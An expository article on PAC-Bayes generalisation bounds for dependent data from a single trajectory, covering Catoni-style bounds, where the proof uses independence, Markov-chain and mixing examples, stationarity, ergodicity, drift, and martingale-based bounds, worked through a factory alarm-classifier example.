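# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for dependent data from a single trajectory

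## PAC-Bayes bounds and the step that needs independent data

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on the true error of a randomised predictor, based on its error on the training data. A randomised predictor has a probability distribution over many prediction rules and draws one at random for each prediction. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit has some slack and an unlucky sample can break it with a small probability δ, which the user chooses in advance. "Bayes" refers to two distributions, a prior and a posterior, whose names come from Bayesian statistics.

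The first PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, gave guarantees "over all IID settings", meaning settings with independent and identically distributed observations. The subject stayed fairly specialised until 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained informative bounds for practical neural networks. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, credits this result with making the theory popular almost at once.

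Much of the data people want to learn from is one long record, such as a machine's sensor log, a country's daily electricity use or a share price. The observations Z_1, ..., Z_n then form a trajectory, a single run of a random process over time, and neighbouring observations resemble one another. Usually nobody can restart the process to collect a second, independent run. Whether a PAC-Bayes bound still holds for such data depends on where its proof uses independence.

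### Risk, prior and posterior

Suppose a factory logs a sensor reading x_t in [0, 1) at each time step t, together with a label y_t that is 1 if the machine was faulty and 0 if it was running normally. Each observation is the pair Z_t = (x_t, y_t). The candidate predictors are 20 threshold classifiers, and classifier j raises an alarm when x_t ≥ j/20. Classifier 20 never raises an alarm because x_t is always below 1.

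A loss function ℓ(θ, Z) scores predictor θ on observation Z with a number between 0 and some constant c. For the alarm classifiers c = 1, with loss 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true risk R(θ) is the expected loss of θ on an observation from the process that generates the data. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the process. The training risk is the average loss on the observed data,

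r(θ) = (1/n) · (ℓ(θ, Z_1) + ... + ℓ(θ, Z_n)),

and the generalisation gap is the difference R(θ) − r(θ).

The prior μ is a distribution over predictors that the user fixes before seeing the data. If the user has no reason to prefer any threshold, a natural choice is to give each of the 20 classifiers weight 1/20. The theorem holds even if the prior is a poor guess. The posterior ρ is any distribution over predictors that the user chooses after seeing the data, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. R(ρ) and r(ρ) are the averages of R(θ) and r(θ) when θ is drawn from ρ.

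The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite set of predictors it is the sum

KL(ρ||μ) = Σ ρ(θ) ln(ρ(θ)/μ(θ)),

and for a continuous set an integral takes the place of the sum. It is zero when ρ = μ and positive otherwise. Under the uniform prior on 20 classifiers, a posterior with all its weight on one of them has divergence ln 20 ≈ 3.0, while a posterior that spreads its weight evenly over five has only ln 4 ≈ 1.4. The divergence is infinite if ρ puts weight where μ has none. That rules out a single exact parameter value under a continuous prior, and it is the reason why PAC-Bayes bounds for models with real-valued parameters concern randomised predictors.

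### The bound for independent data

Alquier's tutorial starts from a bound that is essentially due to Olivier Catoni. Assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that losses lie between 0 and c. Fix the prior μ, the failure probability δ and a number λ > 0 before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the inequality

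R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + λc²/(8n) + (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ

holds for every posterior ρ at the same time.

Increasing the tuning parameter λ raises the first of the two added terms and lowers the second. With n = 10,000 observations, δ = 0.05, and a posterior that puts all its mass on one of the 20 classifiers, KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ) = ln 400 ≈ 5.99. At λ ≈ 692 the two terms are equal, at about 0.0087 each, and the bound on the gap is about 0.017. If the classifier misclassified 12% of the training data, its true error rate would be below 13.8%, with 95% confidence.

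For a given ρ, the best λ is √(8n(KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ)))/c, and with that choice the two terms merge into a square root:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + c√((KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

There is a catch. The best λ depends on ρ, ρ depends on the data, and the theorem needs a λ that does not. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, proved a square-root bound that is valid for all posteriors and contains no λ. For losses between 0 and 1 it reads

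R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √((KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1)).

The extra ln n + 2 removes the need to choose λ in advance. In the factory example, it raises the limit from 0.017 to 0.029.

Another remedy is to apply Catoni's bound at several values of λ, give each an equal share of δ, and keep the best result. With L values on the grid, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(L/δ). *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this method. If the grid consists of the ten powers of e between 1 and 10,000, the limit in the example is 0.021. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) shows that with such geometric spacing the added term grows only like ln ln n. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a form of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ > 0 at once, with a small added term that depends on n. These methods are unnecessary for the 20 classifiers, because the divergence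 from the uniform prior is at most ln 20. The user can therefore fix λ = 692 beforehand, and the limit of 0.017 then holds for every posterior.

These figures are small because there are only 20 candidate predictors. A network with a million weights, each either −1 or +1, gives 2^1,000,000 candidates, and for n = 10,000 the same formula bounds the gap by about 5.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information and is called vacuous. Dependence between observations also makes bounds larger, and a bound for a time series may be valid but vacuous.

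### The proof, and where independence enters

The proof has three steps, and the first involves no probability over the data at all. It is the change-of-measure formula of Donsker and Varadhan. Write E_μ h for the average of a bounded function h(θ) when θ comes from μ, and E_ρ h for its average under ρ. Then

ln E_μ exp(h) = max over all ρ of (E_ρ h − KL(ρ||μ)).

To see why, let ν be the distribution whose weights are proportional to μ(θ)exp(h(θ)). Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

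KL(ρ||ν) = KL(ρ||μ) − E_ρ h + ln E_μ exp(h).

The left side is never negative, and it is zero exactly when ρ = ν, which proves the formula. Now put h(θ) = λ(R(θ) − r(θ)). For every data set and every ρ,

λ(R(ρ) − r(ρ)) ≤ KL(ρ||μ) + ln W, where W = E_μ exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))).

The same formula tells the user which posterior to choose. For fixed λ, minimising the right side of Catoni's bound over ρ means maximising −λr(ρ) − KL(ρ||μ), and with h = −λr the maximum lies at the distribution

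ρ_λ(θ) proportional to μ(θ)exp(−λr(θ)).

This is the Gibbs posterior. At λ = 692, a classifier whose training risk is one percentage point higher than another's gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. A λ near zero leaves the prior almost unchanged, and a very large λ puts nearly all the weight on the classifier with the lowest training risk. The ordinary Bayesian posterior is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = n. McAllester showed that, for a finite set of predictors, some Gibbs distribution also minimises the square-root bound.

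Next comes Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. Applied to W, it gives ln W ≤ ln E[W] + ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where E is the average over data sets. Combining this with the change of measure,

R(ρ) − r(ρ) ≤ (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ) + ln E[W])/λ for every ρ.

W contains the prior but no posterior, so one application of Markov's inequality covers all posteriors at once, including any chosen after seeing the data. The union bound, an older way to allow such a choice, divides the failure probability δ among the predictors. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) call δ a "confidence budget". With 20 equal shares, the result is √(ln(20/δ)/(2n)), which is again 0.017. Division fails in general when the predictors form a continuum, because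 they cannot all have positive shares. Even with finitely many predictors, the PAC-Bayes form can be tighter, since a posterior spread over several similar classifiers has a smaller divergence from the prior. Spreading it over five classifiers instead of one lowers the limit from 0.017 to 0.015.

The argument so far has not used independence, and it has used a bounded loss only to keep W finite. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) states this part as a general theorem that leaves the exponential moment E[W] in the bound. The theorem allows a convex function of the two risks in place of λ(R − r), and different choices of that function recover bounds of the types that McAllester, Seeger and Catoni proved. A numerical bound still requires an upper limit on E[W].

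Because μ does not depend on the data, the averages over predictors and over data sets can change places, so it is enough to limit E[exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)))] for one fixed θ. The training risk is an average of n losses, so the exponential splits into a product with one factor per time step:

exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) = ∏ exp((λ/n)(R(θ) − ℓ(θ, Z_t))).

If the observations are independent, the expectation of this product equals the product of the expectations. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds each factor, since it states that E[exp(sU)] ≤ exp(s²c²/8) for any random variable U with mean zero and values in an interval of length c. With s = λ/n, the product of the n factors is at most exp(λ²c²/(8n)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives the term λc²/(8n) in the theorem, which completes the proof.

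Hoeffding's lemma applies to each time step separately, so it holds whether or not the steps are dependent. The proof uses independence only to replace the expectation of a product with the product of expectations. Alquier observes that the same is true of essentially all the bounds in the tutorial, so any Hoeffding-type inequality that holds for dependent data yields a PAC-Bayes bound for dependent data.

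The theorem itself does not rely on independence, but a common way of improving the prior also does. Users often train the prior on a held-out part of the data. If the observations are independent, that part is independent of the rest, so the prior can still be treated as fixed. On a single trajectory, the two parts come from the same run, so a prior learned from the held-out part is in general not independent of the remaining data.

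### A chain that rarely switches

Suppose the factory's machine moves between its two states according to a symmetric Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. From either state, it switches with probability p = 0.05 per time step. In the long run it spends half its time in each state, and the log is equally likely to start in either. Classifier number 20 never raises an alarm, so its loss is 1 when the machine is in state 1 (faulty) and 0 when it is in state 0. Its true risk is therefore R = 0.5, and its training risk is the fraction of the log during which the machine was faulty.

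If the machine is in its original state with probability 1/2 + a/2 after k steps, then one step later that probability is (1 − p)(1/2 + a/2) + p(1/2 − a/2) = 1/2 + (1 − 2p)a/2. The excess over one half therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2p = 0.9 at every step, and losses k steps apart have correlation 0.9^k.

The variance of the training risk is the sum of all the covariances between pairs of losses, divided by n². A single loss has variance 1/4, so

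Var(r) ≈ (1/(4n)) · (1 + 2(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ...)) = (1/(4n)) · (1 + 2 · 9) = 19/(4n).

Independent observations would give a variance of 1/(4n). The dependence multiplies this by about 19 (18.98 for n = 10,000). The log consists of roughly 500 runs averaging 20 steps, and every reading within a run has the same loss.

For n = 10,000 the standard deviation of the training risk is 0.0218, compared with 0.005 for independent data. The limit of 0.017 on the gap is 3.5 standard deviations for independent data, and a normal approximation puts the chance of exceeding it near 0.03%. For the chain the limit is only 0.79 standard deviations, and the gap exceeds it in about 21% of runs. In each of those runs the machine happened to be faulty for fewer than 4,827 of the 10,000 steps, so the silent classifier looked better than it is. The theorem for independent data guarantees a failure rate of at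 most 5% for all 20 classifiers together. Here a single classifier exceeds the limit in about 21% of runs, so the whole guarantee fails at least that often.

The same failure appears in the proof, in the exponential moment E[W]. With λ/n ≈ 0.069, every normal step multiplies the product by about exp(0.035) and every faulty step by about exp(−0.035). If the steps were independent, these factors would mostly cancel, but here a run of 20 normal steps doubles the product before the machine switches. At λ = 692, Hoeffding's argument bounds ln E[W] by 5.99, but its actual value for this classifier on this chain, computed from the transition probabilities, is about 104.

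The change of measure and Markov's inequality still hold for this data. Anyone who knows p can use the chain's exponential moment in the last step and choose λ again. For a posterior concentrated on the silent classifier, with the same allowance of ln 400, the best λ falls to about 159 and the bound on the gap rises to 0.075, roughly what 526 independent observations would have given. This bound is more than four times the original figure, but it is correct. However, someone with only one sensor log does not know p.

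Researchers have dealt with this by assuming enough about the process to control the exponential moment. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2026) follows Catoni's proof but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Daniel Paulin's inequality for Markov chains. Paulin's inequality requires a positive pseudo-spectral gap, a number that reflects how fast the chain's dependence on its starting state fades. *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Dynamical Systems Including Stable RNNs* (Eringis, Leth and colleagues, 2023) covers predictors with internal memory, and assumes that the data are bounded and weakly dependent and that the effect of a predictor's initial state decays exponentially.

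Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, instead recast the problem as a sequential prediction game, and their argument does not use E[W]. It still needs a sum of losses to stay close to its mean, which independence would normally ensure. They replace independence with an assumption on how quickly the past's effect on the expected loss fades.

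Karagulyan and Alquier point out that earlier bounds for dependent data contain constants that users do not know, such as mixing coefficients (measures of how fast dependence fades), and that a bound is no longer valid if the value assumed for such a constant is wrong. Every extension to a single trajectory replaces the exponential-moment step or its counterpart, which requires an assumption about the process or, in some cases, a change in which risk the bound limits.

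## Which risk one trajectory can estimate: stationarity and ergodicity

With independent observations, the true risk R(θ) has only one meaning. The next reading, a reading a year from now and a reading from an identical machine elsewhere all have the same distribution, and the past gives no information about any of them. On a trajectory, the risk on each of these readings is a different target, and a bound that is correct for one can be far off for another.

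### Marginal, conditional and steady-state risk

The marginal risk is the expected loss on a new observation that has the same distribution as each Z_t but is independent of the whole trajectory. Abélès and colleagues bound this risk, and R(θ) denotes it from here on. The silent classifier, which never raises an alarm, has a marginal risk of 1/2, as before.

The conditional risk is the expected loss at the next step given the path so far:

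R_{n+1}(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, Z_{n+1}) | Z_1, ..., Z_n].

If the machine is running normally at time n, the silent classifier errs at the next step only if the machine switches, so its conditional risk is 0.05. If the machine is faulty at time n, the conditional risk is 0.95. The two cases are equally likely, so the marginal risk is their average, 1/2. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, call the conditional version "path-dependent" and consider it the finer measure because it depends only on the history that actually occurred.

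The difference between the two shrinks as the forecast horizon grows. If the current state is normal, the silent classifier's expected loss k steps later is 1/2 − 0.9^k/2, which is 0.33 at ten steps and within 0.003 of 1/2 at fifty. Its expected average loss is 0.30 over the next 20 steps and 0.455 over the next 100. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) describes this kind of average, over a future stretch and conditional on the sample, as more attractive to interpret for time series. Its own theorems use an independent draw instead, partly to make comparison with other results easier.

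Predictors with memory need a further definition of risk because their expected loss can depend on the time t. For example, a predictor that repeats the last label it saw, with its memory starting at 0, is wrong half the time at the first step and with probability 0.05 at every later step. Eringis and colleagues therefore use the steady-state risk, the limit of the expected loss as t goes to infinity, which is 0.05 here. This limit is useful only if the effect of the initial state fades, which they assume. The label-repeating predictor also has conditional risk 0.05 in either state, because it already uses the last label, which is the part of the path that matters for predicting the next one. The silent classifier ignores the path, so its conditional risk is 0.05 in one state and 0.95 in the other.

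Researchers disagree about which risk to target. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, object that the conditional risk changes with every new observation. Whether the predictor with the lowest training risk also has low conditional risk can depend on chance details, such as the machine's state when the log ends. On a long log, a classifier that never raises the alarm and one that always does both have training risk near 1/2, yet at the next step one errs with probability 0.05 and the other with probability 0.95. Shalizi and Kontorovich prefer the average loss over the indefinite future of the same path, which suits a threshold that will stay installed for years. An operator deciding whether to run the machine for one more step needs the conditional risk, which the ordinary training average does not estimate.

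### What stationarity does in the proof

A process is stationary if, for all t, i and j, the block (Z_t, ..., Z_{t+i}) has the same joint distribution as the shifted block (Z_{t+j}, ..., Z_{t+j+i}). A stationary process can be strongly dependent, and its path need not look steady. The factory log has long runs, but if the machine starts in each state with probability 1/2, the probability that it is faulty one step later is 0.5 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 at every later step. A stationary distribution of the chain is a distribution over states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged.

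By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the exponential moment in the PAC-Bayes proof is at least exp(λ(R(θ) − E[r(θ)])) for a fixed θ. After taking the logarithm and dividing by λ, any shortfall of the expected training risk below R enters the bound at full size, whatever the values of n and λ. Stationarity removes it:

E[r(θ)] = (1/n) · (E[ℓ(θ, Z_1)] + ... + E[ℓ(θ, Z_n)]) = R(θ).

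Dependence does not affect this line, because expectation is linear. The line requires only that each observation has the same distribution. The stronger condition on whole blocks matters for predictors that use several past observations, and it allows one set of coefficients to describe the dependence at all times.

Karagulyan and Alquier define the risk as the expectation of the training average, so the training average is an unbiased estimate of it by definition. If the process is stationary, this risk is also the expected loss on a later observation. Otherwise, a bound on it would apply only to the training period.

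For predictors with memory, the identity fails even on stationary data, because the early predictions depend on an arbitrary initial state. The label-repeating predictor has expected training risk 0.05 + 0.45/n instead of 0.05. Eringis and colleagues therefore introduce the average loss the predictor would have had on the same n steps if it had been running since the infinite past. The expectation of that average is exactly the steady-state risk. They prove one PAC-Bayes inequality for the effect of the initial state and another for the dependence in the data, and the two failure probabilities sum to 2δ.

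### Starting outside the stationary distribution

Kuznetsov and Mohri point out that even a Markov chain is stationary only if it starts in its stationary distribution. Real logs often begin when somebody switches on a new machine. Suppose the machine always starts in the normal state. At step t it is then faulty with probability 1/2 − 0.9^(t−1)/2, so the expected training risk of the silent classifier is about 5/n below its stationary risk of 1/2. This bias is 0.0005 for n = 10,000, which is negligible beside the bound of 0.075 on the gap for this chain, but it is 0.05 for n = 100.

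The same calculation works for other chains. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let d(t) be this distance between the stationary distribution and the chain's distribution after t steps, starting from the state that makes the distance largest. The expected loss at step t differs from R(θ) by at most c · d(t). The mixing time t_mix is the first t at which d(t) is at most 1/4. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012) gives an inequality which implies that d(t) is at most 2^(−k) after k mixing times. The sum of d(t) over all steps is therefore at most 2 · t_mix, so the bias is at most 2c · t_mix/n. For the factory chain, d(t) = 0.9^t/2 and t_mix = 7, so the bound is 0.0014 for n = 10,000, about three times the actual bias.

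One of Paulin's inequalities limits how far the training average strays from its own expectation, so it holds for chains with any starting distribution. A user can drop the assumption of a stationary start and add the bias as a separate term. Discarding the first 50 readings would also cut the factory chain's bias by a factor of nearly 200. Either way, the bound concerns the risk after the machine has settled and may understate or overstate the error during the first few steps.

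For processes that are not Markov chains but still converge to a stationary distribution, *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, restates a theorem that Kuznetsov and Mohri proved in 2014. The theorem splits *n* = *m* · *a* observations into *a* interleaved series of *m* points each, so the bound is as wide as one for *m* observations. The failure probability δ must also exceed *a*(*m* − 1)β(*a*), where β(*a*) is the expected distance from the stationary distribution *a* steps after a known past. For the factory chain with *n* = 10,000 and *a* = 125, this term takes up 0.009 of a δ of 0.05, and the 10,000 observations count as only 80. Most of this loss comes from the dependence between observations, which the theorem handles together with the non-stationary start.

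### One coin, one path

Stationarity fixes the expectation of the training risk, but it does not ensure that the training risk is close to that expectation. Suppose that a single unseen coin toss decides whether the factory received a sound machine or a defective one. A sound machine is faulty at each step with probability 0.1 and a defective one with probability 0.9, and the steps are independent given the toss. The process is stationary because a block of any given length has the same distribution wherever it starts, an equal mixture of the sound and defective cases. The marginal risk of the silent classifier is 1/2, but its training risk on a long log is near 0.1 or near 0.9. The variance of the training risk is 0.16 + 0.09/n, and more data reduces only the second term.

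The PAC-Bayes bound cannot improve on this either. When the machine is sound, the expected training risk is 0.1, so by Jensen's inequality the exponential moment is at least exp(0.4λ). The machine is sound in half the cases, so the overall moment is at least exp(0.4λ)/2. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is at least 0.4 + (ln 10)/λ, which exceeds 0.4 for every λ and n. The gap itself stays near 0.4 on half of all trajectories as n grows.

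The missing property is ergodicity. A stationary process is ergodic if every event that a shift in time leaves unchanged has probability 0 or 1. "The machine is sound" is such an event, but its probability is 1/2. For an ergodic process, the average loss along one path converges to the marginal risk with probability one. The factory chain is ergodic with p = 0.05 but not with p = 0, when its log would be all zeros or all ones. Shalizi and Kontorovich use this last example.

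Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, and each path comes from just one component of the mixture. Shalizi and Kontorovich show that if the components have weights w_1, ..., w_q, and within each component the past and future become independent as the gap between them grows, then the mixture's dependence coefficient β never falls below the sum of w_i(1 − w_i), however large the gap. This sum is 1/2 for the coin, and for a continuous mixture β stays at 1, its maximum. Theorems that require β to shrink to zero therefore exclude such mixtures, even though a single path from the mixture, however long, looks the same as a path from one such component.

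Shalizi and Kontorovich solve the problem by bounding the risk under the component that produced the path. If a bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each component, averaging over the components shows that it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for the mixture. The same argument covers PAC-Bayes bounds, provided that the prior and λ do not depend on the component. In the coin example, Catoni's bound for independent data applies unchanged, and the limit of 0.017 holds around the risk of the machine the factory has. Vladimir Pestov's earlier theorem on the conditional risk of such mixtures needed the sample size for half the error tolerance and a smaller failure probability. Since sample sizes usually grow with the inverse square of the tolerance, that means at least four times as much data.

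This change of target is right for a monitor that will stay on the same machine, but it does not help a company that wants to sell the classifier to other factories. The coin is tossed again for each new machine, so the silent classifier's expected error there is 1/2, but the first log contains only one toss. Estimating the risk on new machines requires logs from many machines.

*Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) explains that an observer can reconstruct a typical infinite path's component from that path alone, and proves that a Bayesian's predictions from finite histories become, in most periods, arbitrarily close to those of somebody who knows the component. In the coin example the observer learns the component quickly, since ten readings with one fault give odds of 43 million to one that the machine is sound. In general, though, Shalizi and Kontorovich note that ergodic processes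 can converge arbitrarily slowly, so ergodicity alone gives no bound for a finite n. For example, a chain that switches extremely rarely is ergodic, but a log of ordinary length may look exactly like a log from a chain with p = 0.

### Drift and the discrepancy

If the process itself changes over time, the training average may have the wrong expectation for good. Kuznetsov and Mohri measure the mismatch with a quantity called the discrepancy. Give each training step a weight q_t, with weights that add up to 1. Then

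disc(q) = max over θ of (R_{n+1}(θ) − Σ q_t E[ℓ(θ, Z_t) | Z_1, ..., Z_{t−1}]).

The discrepancy disc(q) is the largest difference, over all predictors, between the conditional risk at the next step and the weighted average of the conditional risks during training. The theorem is a uniform bound, not a PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's conditional risk at the next step is at most its weighted training risk plus disc(q) plus a finite-sample term. For the 20 alarm classifiers, with 10,000 equal weights and δ = 0.05, the finite-sample term is about 0.035.

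The discrepancy can be positive even when the process is stationary. Suppose the factory's machine is running normally when the log ends. A classifier that almost always raises the alarm has conditional risk near 0.95 at the next step but averaged about 1/2 in training, so with equal weights the discrepancy is close to 0.45. The limit on the silent classifier's next-step error is then about 0.98, which is useless. Suppose instead that the weights are equal on the roughly 5,000 steps that followed a normal step and zero on the rest. If the sensor reading depends only on the machine's current state, each of those steps had the same conditional risk as the coming one, so the discrepancy is zero. The silent classifier's weighted training risk is about 0.05, the sample term rises to 0.049, and the limit falls to about 0.10. These weights depend on the log, so a strict guarantee needs the version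 of the theorem that holds for all weights at once, which has further terms.

This is easy for the factory chain, because we can see from the log which past steps resemble the present. In general we can't compute the discrepancy, because it involves the unobserved Z_{n+1}. Kuznetsov and Mohri estimate from the data how much the last s steps differ from the weighted training period, and assume that those s steps differ little from the next one. This second difference is at most c · γ(s + 1)/2, where γ is the largest change in the conditional distribution from one step to the next, in total variation distance.

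A larger s reduces the error allowance in the estimate but increases the remainder. For the 20 classifiers with equal weights, the allowance is about 0.34 for s = 100 and 0.10 for s = 1,000. At s = 1,000, keeping the remainder below 0.05 requires γ to be at most 0.0001. That may be reasonable for a sensor that ages slowly, but the factory chain violates it because its conditional distribution jumps by 0.9 whenever the machine switches. Some limit on drift is unavoidable. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a 1996 result of Barve and Long, who showed that even with independent observations the error cannot in general fall below the order of (Dγ)^(1/3), where D is the VC dimension, a measure of the richness of the set of predictors. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) likewise observes that discrepancy bounds mean little unless the drift is slow or the discrepancy is small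 over some look-back window.

Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, argue that the discrepancy can be far too pessimistic. In one of their examples, the best prediction is always zero, but the variance of the noise rises as 0.12 + 2.6(t/200)². With equal weights on the past, the discrepancy under squared loss at t = 200 is about 1.7, even though the best predictor has not moved and the old data are as useful as ever for finding it. They propose measuring the "oracle drift" instead, which is the extra risk from using the predictor that was best for the weighted past. In linear regression, the oracle drift grows with the square of a small shift in the problem, while the discrepancy grows in proportion to the shift.

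This criticism applies more to choosing a predictor than to certifying its error. In the noise example, the best predictor's expected squared error rises from an average of about 1.0 in training to 2.7. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error itself, so it would be wrong if it left out the discrepancy. The oracle drift is enough only to bound how much worse the chosen predictor is than the best one available.

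### Regimes that arrive after training

Some processes change abruptly. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint from June 2026, studies an environment that switches between a calm and a crisis regime. Let R_0 and R_1 be a predictor's risks in the two regimes, w the share of crisis steps in training, and p the probability of moving from calm to crisis at the next step. If the present regime is calm, the next-step risk is (1 − p)R_0 + pR_1 and the training mixture has risk (1 − w)R_0 + wR_1. Subtracting gives

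next-step risk − training-mixture risk = (p − w)(R_1 − R_0).

The silent classifier has R_0 = 0 and R_1 = 1, so with w = 0.5 and p = 0.05 the difference is −0.45. If the log comes from a period without faults, w = 0, and the classifier's training risk of zero understates the next-step risk by 0.05.

Poudel tested the idea on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, training five kinds of model on eight-year windows and evaluating them on the following two years. A penalty based on the actual crisis share in those two years had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the gap. The gap was computed from the same difference in crisis shares, so this correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. When Poudel estimated the penalty from the training window alone, the correlation was 0.084, not distinguishable from zero, although a classifier could tell the two regimes apart almost perfectly.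 The design may explain part of this failure, since the training-only penalty uses a one-day switching probability while the gap depends on the crisis share over two years. Even so, an eight-year window contains few switches from which to estimate either quantity.

Poudel also proves a lower bound for training data that contain no crisis. Two possible crises can call for opposite answers to the same readings. The calm data are identical in both cases, so any learner's answer to those readings is wrong in at least one of them. The unavoidable extra risk is proportional to p and to the difference between the two regimes, as measured by the set of predictors, and a longer calm log does not reduce it.

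## Bounds on the conditional risk, which need neither stationarity nor mixing

Drift and a switch of regime cause trouble because the training risk is compared with the risk at some other time. The trouble disappears if the target is the risk at the training steps themselves. Let R_t(θ) be the conditional risk at step t, given Z_1, ..., Z_{t−1}, and let

R̄_n(θ) = (1/n) · (R_1(θ) + ... + R_n(θ))

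be the average conditional risk along the path. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, use this average as their definition of risk. For independent, identically distributed observations it equals the ordinary risk R(θ). For a dependent trajectory it is a different quantity, and Catoni's bound holds for it with the same constants as before.

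### Subtracting the expected loss

A martingale is a running total whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair games. The gambler may choose each stake based on all earlier results, but the expected gain from the next game is still zero.

The losses of the silent classifier are not a fair game, because an error at one step makes an error at the next step very likely. The difference

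D_t(θ) = R_t(θ) − ℓ(θ, Z_t)

is fair. After a normal step the classifier's conditional risk is 0.05, so D_t is 0.05 with probability 0.95 and −0.95 with probability 0.05, which averages to zero. The same holds after a faulty step, and for any process and any predictor, because D_t is a loss subtracted from its own conditional mean. The sum D_1 + ... + D_n is therefore a martingale, and dividing it by n gives R̄_n(θ) − r(θ).

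The exponential-moment step now works one observation at a time. Put s = λ/n. Once the first n − 1 observations are known, only the last factor of the exponential is still random, so

E[exp(s(D_1 + ... + D_n))] = E[exp(s(D_1 + ... + D_{n−1})) · E[exp(sD_n) | Z_1, ..., Z_{n−1}]].

The inner expectation concerns a single variable with mean zero and values in an interval of length c. Hoeffding's lemma bounds it by exp(s²c²/8) whatever the past was. This constant comes out of the outer expectation, and the same argument then removes D_{n−1}, D_{n−2} and so on down to D_1. The result is exp(λ²c²/(8n)), as for independent data, and the rest of Catoni's proof is unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ,

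R̄_n(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + λc²/(8n) + (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

For the silent classifier at λ = 692, the logarithm of the exponential moment is about 104 when the target is the stationary risk and about 1.1 when it is the average conditional risk. The latter value is well below Hoeffding's bound of 5.99.

### The inequalities of Seldin and colleagues

Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, proved a two-sided version of this bound. Their motive was interactive learning, where a learner's earlier choices affect which data it sees next. The Hoeffding–Azuma form assumes that D_t(θ) lies in an interval [α_t, β_t] for every θ and that the user fixes μ and λ in advance. In the notation used here it reads

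|R̄_n(ρ) − r(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(2/δ))/λ + (λ/(8n²)) · Σ (β_t − α_t)².

The logarithm is ln(2/δ) rather than ln(1/δ) because the bound covers both directions. The theorem assumes that the ends of the interval are fixed, whereas D_t lies between R_t − c and R_t, which depend on the past. Hoeffding's lemma needs only the interval's length, c, so each term of the sum is c². In the factory example the limit is 0.018 in either direction, compared with 0.017 for the one-sided bound.

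Intervals of different lengths are useful when observations carry different weights. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the theorem to a weighted mixture of real and synthetic training tasks for a language model. Each interval length is the weight of one task, so the bound widens when a few tasks have large weights.

A second theorem removes the need to choose λ in advance by using a geometric grid of values, each given half the failure probability of the one before. If neighbouring values differ by a factor of 1.2, the limit for the factory is about 0.022.

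The Bernstein form replaces the squared interval lengths with the variance. It assumes |D_t(θ)| ≤ K for all t and θ, and λ ≤ n/K. Let V(θ) be the average over the n steps of the conditional variance E[D_t(θ)² | Z_1, ..., Z_{t−1}]. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

|R̄_n(ρ) − r(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(2/δ))/λ + (e − 2)λV(ρ)/n.

The silent classifier's conditional variance is 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.0475 in either state, far below the 0.25 that Hoeffding's lemma allows for. With λ = 1,400 the limit falls from 0.018 to 0.0096.

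V depends on the unknown process, but Seldin and colleagues note that a sample-dependent upper bound can replace it if the inequality covers a grid of λ values. For a loss of 0 or 1, the conditional variance R_t(1 − R_t) is at most R_t, so V can also be replaced by R̄_n. This works well for a predictor that is rarely wrong. The label-repeating predictor, if it has the same prior weight of 1/20 and a training risk of 0.05, gets a limit of about 0.011 on its gap. The limit for the silent classifier does not improve, because its average conditional risk is near 1/2.

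A third theorem uses the divergence between two coin tosses, kl(p||q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), and gives

kl(r(ρ) || b(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ||μ) + ln((n + 1)/δ))/n.

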